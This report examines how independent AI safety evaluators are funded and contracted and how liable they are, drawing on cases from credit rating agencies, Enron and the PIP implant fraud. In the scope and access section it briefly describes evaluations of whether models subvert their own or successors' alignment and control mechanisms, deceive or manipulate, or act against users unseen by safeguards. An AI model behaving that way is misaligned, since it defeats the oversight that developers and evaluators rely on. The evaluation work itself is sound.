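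An AI evaluator with four developers as clients has neither advantage. If its company supplied 80 per cent of the nonprofit's income and each developer supplied a quarter of the company's profit, each developer would indirectly provide 20 per cent of the nonprofit's income. The nonprofit could hardly call itself independent of the developers, even if it owned all of the company's shares and had never received money directly from any developer.

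The nonprofit can make itself less vulnerable to a fall in the company's profits by deciding in advance how to use them. For example, it could save the dividends until they covered two years of research, and pay its permanent staff only from donations and investment income. It could also use the dividends for grants to outside researchers, as the Lloyd's Register Foundation does. If the company then lost a client, the nonprofit could cut the next year's grants more easily than it could dismiss half its researchers, so it would have less reason to protect the client.

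## Contract terms and liability

After an evaluator has chosen its legal form and decided which entity will carry out its audits, it has to agree terms with the developer. These terms can be the same for a charity as for a venture-backed company. They set what the evaluator may examine, how much of its report the public can read, and who pays if the report is wrong.

Developers and evaluators argued over contract terms in autumn 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the nonprofit METR and the public benefit corporation Apollo Research.

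### Scope and access

The scope clause states the question the evaluator will answer and the models, period and parts of the company it will cover. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month engagement in which six Apollo staff work within OpenAI to find out whether its models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. The work covers whether training rewards such behaviour, whether evaluations can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

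Apollo could not answer these questions by testing only a finished model. Outside testers used to receive the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The agreement gave Apollo only "scoped" access. On 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already welcomed the agreements but objected that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam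 Altman, had pledged in September.

An evaluator can protect itself by listing in the contract the systems, records and staff it needs, with a date for each. The contract also needs a procedure for when the developer refuses a request. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator record each request and its reasons, that the developer offer an alternative if it objects, and that an arbitrator make a binding decision if the two still disagree. Their proposal would also treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a developer could not improve its report by withholding information. No public body does this arbitration yet, but the parties can name a private arbitrator. The arbitrator would need to decide quickly, since a month-long dispute would use up a quarter of Apollo's pilot.

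Assessments are easier to complete when they address a narrow question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Transluce could complete this work thoroughly and still learn little about whether a particular model is safe, so its contract should prevent OpenAI from advertising the report as proof of safety.

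Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is much larger and less defined. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work on attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Evaluators would be able to watch models in training and speak to employees, but Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

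Anthropic and its evaluator, Accenture, are each other's customers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic could respond to a harsh report by offering Accenture worse terms on the software. A clause forbidding either company to end or reprice one deal because of the other would help, though a breach would be hard to prove.

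Developers want restrictions on the evaluators' staff as well. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported two measures under discussion to stop leaks: having the developer's employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The second is a reasonable precaution, but it would constrain a small organisation. An evaluator with 12 qualified people and teams of six could serve only two developers at a time, and could not lend a specialist from one team to the other. Observers could do more harm, because employees may be less frank about a safety problem when a colleague is listening.

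Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even with good access, embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. A contract could name these claims and require the developer's senior managers to respond in writing to the findings before releasing the model.

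### Corrections, redactions and the right to publish

Most developers will want to read a report before it is published, and an evaluator should usually let them, because they may notice something the evaluator has misunderstood. The contract's terms for this review determine who controls the final text. If the developer may only comment, the evaluator decides what to publish. A right to redact lets the developer remove passages, and a veto lets it suppress the whole report.

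METR worked under different versions of these terms at Anthropic within a few weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed on 20 October that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change any conclusion. The terms were weaker than METR's newer ones because the work had begun earlier.

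On 5 November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described a narrower right, which let Anthropic redact non-public information. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Without that disclosure, a reader of the finished report could not distinguish a minor deletion from one that removed the main evidence.

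A public dispute arose after the first engagement and before the second. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

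Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to Reuters. Anthropic said that evaluators it already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new organisations while it established the relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports, and said it removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose substantial changes.

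Anthropic's answer suggests that reputation gives an evaluator more bargaining power than legal form does. A new charity would have to let the developer approve its reports, while METR would not. This is unfortunate because readers most need unedited reports from new evaluators, which have no track record to judge them by.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The definition of "sensitive" therefore affects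 what METR can publish. A person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, if a developer's monitoring system has a serious gap, both the system's design and the gap may be confidential.

A developer's pressure on a draft can also be invisible to readers. In August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack after six days on site at OpenAI. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else relevant to their conclusions was missing, apart from exclusions they identified. Some of those edits may well have improved the report, but a softer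 emphasis can change what readers take from it. A contract should therefore limit the developer's comments to factual errors and confidential material, and the evaluator should log the changes it makes.

A deadline for the developer's review of a draft also matters, because without one the developer can delay the report until the model is out of date. The contract could allow 14 days and treat silence as consent.

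Evaluators disagree with developers, and sometimes with each other, about how much they need to publish. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are too immature for society to rely on opaque judgements. On this view, evaluators need the right to publish their evidence as well as their conclusions, so that other researchers can check the conclusions. Anthropic replies in effect that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it prefers to show the evidence to evaluators and have them explain their reasoning.

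Kalkar and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the developer and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a structured statement of the scope, the overall result and the limitations. That would guarantee a minimum of public disclosure for every evaluation, but it would reduce disclosure if developers treated it as the maximum, since METR already publishes much more of its reasoning.

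The autumn's agreements look uneven when measured against the access and publication headings of the AEF-1 standard. The arrangement for METR's embedded team is strong on access and fairly strong on publication. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", but Apollo's access has shrunk. The terms of METR's October review would be hard to reconcile with a right to publish because they gave Anthropic a veto, although Anthropic never used it. A private standard binds a developer only if the contract adopts it, so an evaluator that wants these protections needs to have them written into the contract.

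### Ending the engagement

A developer that cannot veto a report may still be able to prevent it by ending the contract before the evaluator has written it. The evaluator therefore needs to keep its right to publish after termination, at least for work it has finished, and its right to be paid for that work. If the confidentiality clause prevents it from publishing its findings, it should still be free to disclose that the engagement ended early and who ended it.

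The contract should allow the evaluator to withdraw. Otherwise, an evaluator that loses access partway through an evaluation may have to choose between breaching the contract and putting its name on work it can no longer do properly.

Developers often ask contractors to destroy confidential files when the work ends. An auditor covered by California's AB 1405 cannot agree to that without an exception for the records it must keep under that law.

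### Indemnity and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from specified events. A developer may ask for one in case the evaluator leaks its secrets, which is a real risk. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was lost and has since spent more on security.

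An unlimited indemnity would be reckless for a small evaluator. A leaked frontier model might cost its developer billions of dollars, while the evaluator might be earning $2 million from the engagement. Evaluators usually do better to cap their liability at a multiple of the fee or at their insurance limit, and to reduce the risk of a leak by leaving the most valuable material on the developer's own computers.

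The evaluator may want an indemnity in return, under which the developer would pay its legal costs if a third party sues over the report. This is attractive to a small organisation, but it makes the evaluator rely on the developer just when their interests may conflict. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long held that an accountant who receives such an indemnity from an audit client is not independent. An indemnity limited to losses caused by false information from the developer is easier to justify.

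Professional liability insurance covers claims that an evaluator's work was careless, and cyber insurance covers many losses from a breach. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, whatever the date of the work, so an evaluator that closes in 2030 would need extended cover for a lawsuit in 2032 about an audit from 2028. Evaluators should also check that the policy does not exclude AI risks.

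### What limited liability protects

Corporations and most similar entities have limited liability, so their owners can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the organisation's debts. This does not protect the organisation itself, and its creditors can claim everything it owns.

Suppose a court orders an evaluator to pay $20 million. The evaluator has $6 million in assets and $5 million of insurance that covers the claim. The claimants can collect $11 million, and the evaluator will probably close. Shareholders who invested $4 million lose it all, but they can't be made to pay the remaining $9 million. If the evaluator is a nonprofit, it has no shareholders to protect, and the claimants can generally take its cash, software and test questions, even though donors paid for them.

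Limited liability does not protect people from liability for their own wrongdoing. An auditor who knowingly signs a false report can be sued personally, whatever the organisation's legal form. Directors who only supervised have more protection, and US federal law shields unpaid directors of nonprofits from many claims of ordinary negligence.

If a nonprofit owns the company that signs the audits, a claim against the company does not normally extend to the nonprofit's endowment. But the two must operate separately in practice. A court may hold the nonprofit responsible if it treated the company's money as its own or deliberately left the company without enough money to meet foreseeable claims.

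### When outsiders can sue

The developer can sue the evaluator for breach of contract if the evaluator did not take the care the contract required. Outsiders have no contract with the evaluator, and American courts have been reluctant to let them recover purely financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on accounts the borrower's auditors had carelessly certified. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", but he left auditors open to claims for fraud.

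Courts have since allowed claims by readers whom the auditor had in mind. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client, but that people the auditor intended to influence can sue for negligent misrepresentation. New York courts require a closer connection between the auditor and the reader. English courts also consider whether the auditor knew who would use the report and for what purpose.

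Courts are more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman sue a magazine's publisher after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. The publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes. An AI auditor that lets a developer put its mark on a consumer product could face a similar claim.

| Person harmed by a careless report | Usual position in the United States |
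|---|---|
| Developer that commissioned it | Can sue, subject to any cap in the contract |
| Insurer or lender that the auditor knew would rely on it | Can often sue for negligent misrepresentation |
| Investor or business customer who came across it later | Usually needs to prove fraud |
| Person physically injured by the product | May be able to sue for negligence, particularly if the auditor endorsed the product |

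An auditor can limit financial claims by specifying who may rely on its report and for what purposes. This is in tension with its public role, because if an evaluator publicly says its report shows that a model is safe but also says nobody may rely on it, readers have good reason to doubt the report's value.

### The PIP breast-implant case

The dispute over implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) tested these principles in Europe for more than a decade. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

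Under European law, a notified body had to approve PIP's quality system before PIP could sell its implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group. The group's ultimate owner is a registered association, which has members but no shareholders, so no outside investor stood to profit from a lenient inspection, although PIP did pay the group's fees.

TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design documents and quality procedures. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During that time it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation that year, and a French court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

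With PIP insolvent, patients sued its inspector, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sought €40,000. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the inspector had been obliged to do. In February 2017 the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court accepted that the system existed to protect patients, but left the question of whether they could claim damages to national law.

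Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017 because none of the established facts should have alerted TÜV Rheinland to a problem. The same court was more open to liability in a 2020 case brought by a health insurer. It ruled that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients under German law if it breached its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court.

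In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. An important issue was whether proper checks would have revealed that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it produced. Disputes over individual claimants and the amount of compensation continued after the judgment.

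The French courts held TÜV Rheinland responsible for missing signs it should have noticed, even though PIP had deceived it. Being owned by an association gave TÜV Rheinland no defence and did not lead it to make surprise visits. An AI auditor would face a similar argument if it approved a developer's written safety procedures without checking them against computer logs. The auditor's contract should therefore let it visit unannounced and inspect original records, because a court may later ask why it did not do so.

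AI auditors may be better protected than PIP's auditor was, because the largest AI developers have far more money than PIP had and injured people would have less need to pursue the auditor. That would change if the damage exceeded the developer's resources or the developer were a small company.

### Audits as evidence, and proposed immunity

Some American proposals would give audits a role in lawsuits. Connecticut's pilot offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This means a company sued over harm from an AI system can use its verification in its defence. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified models legal protection against some injury claims. Kalkar and colleagues list no comparable benefit among the main provisions of the act that passed.

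A benefit of this kind gives developers a reason to volunteer for verification, but also a stronger interest in a favourable result. It makes a verifier's mistake more harmful to the person suing, and revoking the verifier's approval afterwards would not compensate that person.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would go further by giving licensed auditors (IVOs) immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Kalkar and colleagues do not list such immunity among the main provisions of the narrower FRONTIER Act.

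The case for protecting auditors from liability is serious. A frontier model could cause losses thousands of times larger than an auditor's fee, and no small evaluator could buy enough insurance to cover them. Without protection, some evaluators would leave the field, and the rest might qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could use them. Developers could also sue over an adverse finding, and the legal fees might ruin a research group even if it won. Supporters can add that a federal licensing body could discipline careless auditors by revoking their licences.

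But carelessness is much more common than deliberate misconduct, and the draft would give auditors immunity for it. If the PIP patients had needed to prove wilful misconduct, TÜV Rheinland's failure to check the records would probably not have been enough. Immunity would also make misconduct harder to find, because a claimant whose case fails at the start never sees the auditor's files. The worst outcome would be to combine immunity with special evidentiary value for audits, because a careless audit could then help a developer defeat an injured person's claim while that person could not sue the auditor.

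Legislators could give auditors strong protection when a developer sues over an adverse report made in good faith, since those suits would discourage the findings the public most needs. For negligent approvals, they could cap damages and require auditors to carry insurance up to the cap. An auditor that charged $2 million might, for example, be liable for up to $20 million. This would give the auditor and its insurer a reason to check the work, and the auditor would know in advance how much cover to buy, though the sum would not pay for a catastrophe.

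## The record of auditors run as companies and partnerships

For-profit credit rating agencies and accounting firms have evaluated other businesses for more than a century. The largest rating agencies belong to companies with outside shareholders, while accounting firms have mostly been partnerships owned by people who work in them. In both industries, the business being examined usually pays for the rating or audit. Comparing the two helps to separate the effect of who owns an auditor from the effect of who pays it.

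### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that sell bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used that four-year gap to compare the ratings that the two agencies gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it cannot easily explain why S&P's caught up.

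The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. It cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that had "lower credit quality", as Jiang and colleagues put it in the published version. This suggests that S&P was responding to its new customers, since a general change of method would have affected other bonds too.

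Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. It attributes this to issuers sharing more non-public information with agencies they have contracts with. AI evaluators face the same trade-off between independence and access, because a developer may show more to evaluators it hires. A law that guaranteed access would let evaluators get the information without taking the developer's money.

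Credit ratings have not been reliably better when investors, rather than bond issuers, pay for them. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so these investors gain when risky, high-interest bonds get good ratings.

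The readers of an AI audit could also want it to be lenient. A bank allowed to use only verified AI models might prefer a lenient verifier if that let it use a cheaper or more capable model. Having customers rather than developers pay for audits would help only if the customers wanted accurate reports.

### What changed when Moody's listed its shares

Moody's belonged to the business information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separate listed company. Issuers paid it both before and after, so researchers could study a change of ownership without a change in who paid.

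Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2013), in *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?*, again used S&P for comparison, because it remained part of the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout. They measured the gap between the two agencies' ratings in notches, the steps on a scale of 21 grades:

| | 1995–1999 | 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| New corporate bonds in the sample | 5,722 | 2,783 |
| Moody's average rating compared with S&P's | 0.302 notches lower | 0.286 notches higher |

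The shift of 0.588 notches was worth about 0.13 percentage points of interest to an issuer. S&P's ratings showed no sign of change, so most of the shift came from Moody's. The shift was larger for big issuers, for companies that had narrowly missed a higher S&P rating, and in industries where the rival agency Fitch had a large share of the market. Moody's higher ratings did not predict defaults any better.

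Kedia and colleagues also looked at collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), bundles of debt that banks divide into slices and sell. Before the listing, Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to a slightly smaller part of each deal than S&P did. Afterwards it gave AAA to a slightly larger part, a swing of about 5 per cent of the deal. This result is weaker because both agencies had fully rated only 39 deals in the earlier period.

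The study covers one event at one company and acknowledges that it may have missed another factor that affected Moody's more than S&P. It does rule out some rival explanations, including competition from Fitch, since Moody's ratings also became more generous in industries where that competition had barely grown.

Even if the listing caused the change, the study does not compare investor ownership with nonprofit ownership. Moody's had belonged to a listed company before 2000, and S&P belonged to another, McGraw-Hill. The listing gave Moody's its own share price, which tied its managers' rewards much more closely to ratings revenue. Fees from issuers made up 80 per cent of Moody's revenue in 2007 but 33 per cent of McGraw-Hill's. The evidence therefore counts most against an evaluator that gives its managers shares in a business that does little besides evaluations, and is less relevant to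 one with patient private owners.

Who the shareholders are may matter too. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave more favourable ratings to companies in which those two shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. A venture fund with large stakes in both an AI evaluator and a developer could create the same problem.

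### Ratings and the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that most of the increase came from complex products.

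Many of the ratings were badly wrong. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of such securities in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which it had rated AAA.

Former Moody's employees blamed the listing for a culture that put revenue first. One of them, Richard Michalek, testified that "the threat of losing business to a competitor, even if not realized," had undermined the agency's independence. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told the inquiry that he saw no particular difference in culture after the listing.

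It is hard to blame the failures at Moody's on its stock market listing alone, because S&P's ownership had not changed and Senate investigators concluded that both agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis for money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributed the failures at Moody's to several causes, including faulty computer models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few resources despite record profits, and the lack of meaningful public oversight. The faulty models would have led even an honest agency to make serious mistakes.

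### Reforms that kept the issuer as customer

Congress gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) more power over credit rating agencies in 2006. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added an Office of Credit Ratings and annual examinations of the agencies. But the act did little about issuers paying for their own ratings, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported.

Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the SEC assign a credit rating agency to each new security, which would have stopped issuers from choosing a lenient one. Congress instead asked the SEC to study the idea. The SEC reported in 2012, and issuers still choose their agencies. The Bertelsmann Foundation proposed a nonprofit international rating agency, but it was never set up. Supporters of a central fund for AI evaluations will probably meet similar resistance, and they may find it easier to change who pays for evaluations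 before the industry's habits are settled.

Dodd-Frank also tried to make agencies more liable for ratings that appeared in the legal documents for a bond sale. The agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings there. New offerings of some bonds stalled, and the SEC suspended its requirement to include the ratings. AI auditors could respond to heavy liability in the same way if developers had few other auditors to choose from.

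The annual examinations have found problems. In 2013, the SEC found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and that four smaller agencies had failed to separate their analysts from their business staff (Carrier Management, 2013). The SEC did not name any of them, so bond investors could not tell which agencies to avoid. A regulator of AI auditors would protect readers of audits better by publishing its findings about each auditor.

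### Why accountants control audit firms

The partners in an accounting firm own it. They contribute capital when they join, share the profits, and usually get their capital back when they leave. Traditionally, they could not sell their share to an outside investor. Kedia and colleagues note that firms whose judgements financial markets rely on have often chosen to be partnerships or private companies to avoid conflicts between clients and public shareholders.

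American states generally require licensed accountants to hold a majority of the ownership and votes in a firm that performs audits. This requirement gives control to people who can lose their licences, and so their careers, for breaking professional rules. A state board has no comparable power over an investor who presses the firm to keep a profitable client. AI evaluation has no equivalent licence yet, so a state could not simply copy the requirement.

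Partners used to be personally responsible for one another's mistakes, which gave each a strong reason to watch the others. In the 1990s the large American firms became limited liability partnerships, in which a partner generally does not have to pay for a colleague's negligence, so partners had less reason to watch one another.

A partnership has no outside shareholders, but its partners still have a profit motive. They are not bound by a non-distribution constraint, so they keep what they earn from clients.

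### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed. Enron had used a network of separate entities to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and Andersen had approved those accounts. In November 2001 Enron restated its profits going back to 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

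Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. California's AB 1405 would bar an AI auditor from a similar arrangement.

In February 2001 a group of Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They recognised the risk from Enron's aggressive accounting, and also noted that Andersen's fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep the client. A few weeks later, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an internal expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen removed him from his role advising on the client.

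The consulting work made Enron a more valuable client, but it does not explain the whole failure. The audit alone brought in $25 million a year, enough to make a partner reluctant to lose the client. Later research on whether consulting fees lower audit quality is mixed.

A limit on how much of a firm's revenue can come from one client would not have caught the problem either. Enron supplied roughly 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, far below the 10 or 15 per cent that accountants treat as a warning sign. But the Houston partner and team who looked after Enron did depend on it. A large firm that audits AI developers should therefore check how much each partner's pay and promotion, as well as the firm's total income, depend on one client.

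### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. For listed companies, it changed the auditor's position in several ways:

- An auditor may not provide certain other services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuations, internal auditing and management work. It may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves.
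- The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over to colleagues after five years. The company may keep the same firm indefinitely.
- A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires the auditor and sets its fee.
- A firm generally cannot audit a company for a year after a member of its audit team becomes one of that company's top executives.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers and inspects audit firms, writes auditing standards and can punish violations.

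Under the Act, the audited company still pays the auditor. A committee of directors is less involved in preparing the accounts than the finance chief, but the directors still work for the company and may prefer a smooth audit. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be a committee of outside directors that chose the evaluator and received its report before management could ask for changes.

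Rotating partners is also difficult in a small organisation. If an evaluator has only two senior people who understand frontier models, they would have to swap clients every five years. Asking an outside specialist to review each major report might work better.

### The oversight board after two decades

The PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and must approve its rules and budget. A levy funds the budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Listed companies pay according to their market value, and brokers and dealers also pay a share. A company cannot reduce its levy by choosing a lenient auditor, and an audit firm cannot cut the PCAOB's income by objecting to an inspection.

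Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. They review a selection of audits to check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023, they found insufficient evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they inspected. The rate fell to 39 per cent in 2024, and from 26 to 20 per cent at the four largest firms. The reports published in August 2026 again indicated better results at the six largest firms, according to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026).

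Inspectors often choose riskier audits, and an auditor can reach the right answer with too little evidence, so these figures do not mean that a fifth of big companies' accounts are false. But the failure rates were high more than 20 years after Enron, in a profession with licences, detailed standards and regular inspections. AI auditors have much less of each, so some of their early work is likely to be poor whatever their legal form.

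Auditors can corrupt the inspections meant to check their work. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then revised the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A body that re-checks AI audits would need to keep secret which audits it plans to examine and limit the movement of staff between itself and the auditors.

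The levy has not protected the PCAOB from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The provision failed because it broke the Senate's rules for such bills. The SEC then replaced most of the board. In June 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, planned to revamp inspections and a new standard on how firms control quality.

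In July, the PCAOB named 12 people to a council on modernising inspections (Bramwell, 2026, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*). In August, it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It also held its first public comment period on its agenda and then updated the agenda (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

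The new approach may make inspections more useful, but closing that office leaves the people who rely on audits with less representation. Results will also be harder to compare over time if inspectors change what they look for. An oversight body for AI auditors could have secure funding and still lose its independence if one official could replace its board.

### Outside investors in accounting firms

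Private investors have found a way to buy into accounting despite the ownership rules. In 2021 the investment firm TowerBrook put money into EisnerAmper, a large American accounting firm, and many similar deals followed. Grant Thornton, one of the six largest firms in the United States, sold a majority stake in its non-audit business to investors led by New Mountain Capital in 2024. Such a deal normally works as follows:

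1. The partnership divides into an audit firm and an advisory company.
2. Licensed accountants keep control of the audit firm.
3. Investors buy shares in the advisory company, which takes the tax and consulting work.
4. The advisory company supplies the audit firm with staff, offices and technology, and charges for them.

The new money can pay for technology, acquisitions and the retirement of older partners. It also gives younger staff a chance to own shares. AI evaluators seek these benefits when they become companies.

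The fourth step can give investors influence that they do not have through votes. Suppose an audit firm earns $100 million and pays the advisory company $85 million for staff and services, leaving $15 million for its partners. If the advisory company raises its charges by $5 million, the partners lose a third of their income. The partners may also own shares in the advisory company, so they could gain by keeping an audit client happy and then introducing it to the consultants. An AI evaluator that paired an audit entity with an investor-owned company would need to fix these charges well in advance and require an independent director to approve any increase.

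Investors also expect to sell their stakes. In January 2025, a little over three years after investing in another accounting firm, Citrin Cooperman, New Mountain agreed to sell its stake to Blackstone.

Evidence on audit quality is still limited because most of the deals are recent. Grant Thornton was among the six firms in the inspection reports of August 2026, but the improved results across the group do not show how investors affected Grant Thornton. The study of Moody's listing is a reason for caution, but it is only indirect evidence because a private fund does not face a daily share price and state law keeps investors from controlling the audit firm.

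### Does reputation keep such firms honest?

Defenders of for-profit auditors argue that an auditor sells credibility, so it would lose more from a scandal than from losing any single client. Andersen's collapse seems to support this. Clients left the firm in large numbers in early 2002, and a jury convicted it that June of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of a firm that had employed about 85,000 people.

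That punishment came too late for Enron's shareholders, and the threat of it had not stopped Andersen from risking its reputation for a client that provided 0.6 per cent of its revenue. The firm had already been warned in June 2001, when it paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, another client with false accounts. The people who decide whether to challenge a client may gain from its fees for years before anyone discovers a mistake, and thousands of colleagues who had no part in it then bear the loss.

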